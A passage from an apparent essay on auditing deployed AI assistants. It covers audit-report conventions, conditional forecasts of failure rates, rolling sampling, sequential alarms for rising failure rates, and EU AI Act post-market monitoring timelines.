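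SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine how a service company protects its systems and data, contain nearly the same sentence. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the platform on which METR tests AI models, as of 1 August 2025. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2025) covers a British cloud-hosting company from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. The auditors signed both reports months later but didn't extend either opinion to the day of signing.

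ANS's auditors also state that they did not examine the controls at Microsoft, which provides ANS's cloud hosting through Azure, or the precautions that ANS expects its customers to take. Their opinion that ANS met its security commitments holds only if both worked throughout the period. An auditor of an AI company could add a similar condition if, for example, the company filters some inputs with another firm's software that she hasn't tested.

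The warning about the future is much less informative. Its wording is almost identical for corporate accounts, a hosting company and a platform for testing AI, so a reader can't tell which changes would matter most in each case. The AI auditor should replace "changes in conditions" with specific changes, such as a new model or a new group of customers.

The PCAOB's instructions to auditors on the passage of time are a better model. An auditor who tests a control in September but must give an opinion as of 31 December has to decide how much more evidence she needs for the remaining months. This depends on how risky the control is, how strong the earlier evidence was, how long the gap is, and whether anything important may have changed. If the risk is low enough, asking the company's staff may be sufficient.

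An auditor can sometimes rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control without repeating it, but she has to verify that the program hasn't changed and keep testing the company's safeguards against unauthorised changes. She must still retest the control eventually, because it can stop working even if nobody changes the code. In the PCAOB's example, a program's designers assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts, and the control stops working when someone starts entering negative ones.

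An AI model can fail in the same way when users start sending requests that it handles badly. The company's promise to keep version 4.2 in place until January therefore supports only part of a forecast, and the auditor also needs evidence about what people will send.

### Adding a forecast without blending it in

Fogliato and colleagues report pass rates for conversations that their own software set up. They write that a claim about real traffic would need a named target population and a sampling or bridging argument that connects the audited conversations to it. Otherwise, "a larger sample does not, by itself, justify inference outside the audit". The October log probably resembles December's traffic more closely than invented scenarios would, but the auditor still needs the same kind of argument to make a claim about December.

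Williams and colleagues at OpenAI state a similar limit on their own forecasts, which they call "estimates conditional on the sampled traffic distribution". They mention, for example, that a privacy update could change which conversations are available to sample.

The auditor can write her bridging argument in two steps. The first is a conditional bound, which follows from the certificate and one of the drift formulas:

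> If no type of request is more than three times as common in December as in October, and each type fails at the same rate as in October, then with 95% confidence the same reviewer would find failures in at most about 0.3% of December's conversations.

This is a mathematical result, and it would still be correct if both conditions turned out to be false. For the same reason, it gives the hospital no idea whether to expect a rate below 0.3%. For that, the auditor has to judge whether the conditions will hold, which is the second step:

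> The auditor issued this forecast for December 2026 on 30 November 2026. The auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that both conditions will hold. No type of request has more than doubled its share of traffic over any two months since October 2024, and the company plans no changes to the assistant before January. The forecast is void if the company changes the model, its standing instructions or its tools, or admits a new class of customer. The company will announce any such change within a day. The forecast expires on 31 December 2026. In January, the auditor will grade 3,000 randomly chosen December conversations under the same rules and publish the result.

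Together, the two statements leave up to a 25% chance that a ceiling produced this way will be too low, with 5% from the draw and 20% from the conditions. Only the 5% comes from sampling theory, so the auditor shouldn't combine them into "75% confidence" as if she had calculated both.

She should also put the forecast in a separate part of her report. ANS's report has a section for management's replies to the problems the auditors found, and the auditors state that they haven't tested anything in it. Under the PCAOB's even stricter rule, an auditor who can't give an opinion because the company restricted her work must not list the procedures she did carry out, because they might "overshadow the disclaimer". The phrase "random sample of 3,000" could similarly make a forecast seem better supported than it is, so it belongs in the certificate.

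An auditor should choose carefully which conditions void her forecast, because if she lists enough of them she can never be wrong. If she added "or if users' behaviour changes significantly", the company could argue whenever the failure rate rose that behaviour must have changed. Each condition should be an event that an outsider can date and confirm, preferably before anyone knows the failure rate. The auditor should publish December's result even if the forecast is voided, and report how many of her past forecasts were voided.

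A forecast needs an expiry date, but a certificate doesn't, because a correct statement about October 2026 will still be correct in 2030. The auditor can choose the forecast's expiry date based on her evidence. If she has only compared months that were two months apart, she has no basis for forecasting all of 2027. A planned model update is another natural end point.

When December is over, the January sample may not show clearly whether the rate was above or below 0.3%. At a true rate of 0.3%, it would contain nine failures on average. Three or fewer would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.3%, and 15 or more would show that it was above. With 4 to 14 failures, she would need a larger sample to settle the question.

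The auditor must use the same grader as in October, because a change of grader could look like a change in the system. Williams and colleagues also keep the same grader. After a release, they check whether their list missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones. An auditor who checked only the overall rate could miss a new kind of failure that had replaced an old one.

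One month's result can't show whether 80% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that the conditions would hold. If the auditor made 20 such forecasts and the conditions held in only 10 cases, her readers would know to discount the next one.

### Sampling each new period as it arrives

The auditor can reduce how far ahead a forecast has to reach by issuing rolling certificates, each based on a fresh random sample drawn as a period ends. Ten million conversations a month is about 330,000 a day. Suppose she samples 430 of them each day, which takes about 14 hours to grade. If a day's sample contains no failures, the ceiling on that day's failure rate is about 0.7%. Seven such samples total 3,010 conversations and, if traffic is even over the week, give a weekly ceiling of about 0.1%, as low as her ceiling for all of October.

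Each certificate still describes past traffic, but the hospital now needs to assume only that this week's traffic resembles last week's. A week leaves less time for ordinary drift, although a model update could still change the failure rate overnight.

Over a year, the small chance of error in each certificate adds up. If the true rate were just above the ceiling every week, she should expect two or three of her 52 weekly certificates to be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 52 are right, she would have to calculate each at about 99.9% confidence, which raises the weekly ceiling to 0.23%.

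Daily samples also reveal sudden problems. If the failure rate jumps to 1%, a sample of 430 will contain at least one failure with a probability of

$$1-0.99^{430}\approx 98.7\%$$

But by the end of that day, the assistant will have failed about 3,300 times, and it will keep failing while the reviewer works through the sample. Daily sampling can shorten an outbreak but can't protect the first few thousand users. It is also nearly useless against very rare failures. If one conversation in 100,000 fails, about three people a day are affected, and the auditor would wait almost eight months on average before one of those conversations appeared in her sample.

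She can't treat every failure as an emergency either, because at a steady rate of 0.1%, about 35% of her daily samples would contain at least one. She could wait for three failures in a day, which would happen on only about 1% of days at that rate. But over a month of daily checks, she would still have a 25% chance of at least one false alarm, and if the failure rate jumped to 1%, she would have only an 80% chance of catching it on the first day.

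### Alarms that allow for constant checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for people who want to check continually. The monitor starts with an upper bound U on the old failure rate and chooses a tolerance ε, the increase she is prepared to accept. After each new graded item, she calculates a lower bound Lₜ on the average failure rate since monitoring began. She raises the alarm if

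$$L_t>U+\varepsilon$$

These lower bounds remain valid however often the auditor checks them. If the average failure rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. New traffic may drift throughout, and harmless changes don't trigger an alarm. For example, a surge in recipe requests would have no effect unless failures rose too. The monitor needs grades for new items, but they can arrive late or in batches.

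For yes-or-no grades, the auditor could use a simpler test in the tradition of the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose she will tolerate a failure rate of 0.3% and wants to detect a jump to 1%. She starts with a score of 1. She multiplies it by 1%/0.3%, or about 3.33, for each failure, and by 99%/99.7%, or about 0.993, for each acceptable conversation. She raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. While the failure rate is at most 0.3%, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

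If the rate is 1% from the start, the alarm takes about 700 graded conversations on average. That is less than two days of sampling, but the assistant would fail more than 5,000 times in that time. Smaller increases take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* gives a general result in which the expected delay is inversely related to the size of the increase. The auditor's test would take more than a month on average to detect a rate of 0.6%, because she designed it to detect 1%.

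A long quiet period can also delay the alarm. At a rate of 0.1%, the score shrinks so much in a month that a later jump to 1% would take weeks to bring it back up. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe repeatedly starting new tests and raising the alarm when any one of them does. The auditor could start one every morning. But if she keeps adding tests indefinitely, a false alarm may eventually become certain, so she has to plan for the average time until one occurs. With an alarm level of 20, that average is at least 20 days if the rate stays at 0.3%. Raising the level to 1,000 makes it at least 1,000 days, but detecting a jump to 1% would then take three or four days.

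The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to maintain a post-release monitoring system and a written plan for it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new starting dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

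The amendment kept the duty to monitor but dropped a planned binding template. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the European Commission must instead publish guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists monitoring and incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026 for some systems linked to regulated products. A provider of such a system should get legal advice before assuming that it has until 2028.

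### Decisions the narrow claim supports

A company deciding whether to release a new model may object that a certificate about the old one is useless. The objection is partly right, because the auditor can't issue a certificate for a model that has no traffic log yet, and October's result alone can't show that a December release would be safe.

The certificate can answer some questions about October. Suppose the company's contract with a customer allows failures in at most 0.2% of that month's conversations. If a random sample of 3,000 conversations contains at most one failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the company complied. Eleven or more failures would show with the same confidence that it didn't. Two to ten failures would be inconclusive, so the contract should specify in advance whether such a result counts as compliance.

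The certificate also helps the company budget for compensation. If the company owes $20 for every failed conversation in October, the ceiling of 0.13% means about 13,200 payments at most, so it could set aside $265,000. The ceiling doesn't identify which conversations failed, so the company would still have to search the log or invite claims to find out whom to pay. If 20,000 valid claims arrived, the company would know that the ceiling was wrong, perhaps because the reviewer had missed a common kind of failure.

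In a release decision, the auditor can use October's result as a baseline for judging the new model. Suppose the company gives the new model to a small share of its users, chosen at random, and the auditor draws 3,000 of their conversations. If both models had the same low failure rate, each failure would be equally likely to turn up in either sample. The chance that five failures would all come from the new model's sample would then be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Five failures against October's zero would be good evidence that the failure rate had risen, though the cause could be something else that changed after October rather than the model. To help tell which, the auditor could also grade a new sample of the old model's conversations from the same days.

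A bad result for October can affect the decision more directly. If the auditor had found that 2% of conversations failed, the company would need a specific reason to expect better results in hospitals before offering them the same version.

Keeping the certificate separate from the forecast also lets people who disagree about the future use the same evidence. If the hospital thinks its patients will ask far more medical questions than October's users did, it can replace the auditor's factor of three with a factor of ten, which raises the conditional bound from 0.3% to 1%. If it expects requests that don't appear in the October log, it can reject the forecast and ask for a pilot. It couldn't do either if the auditor had reported only that "the system fails less than 0.1% of the time".
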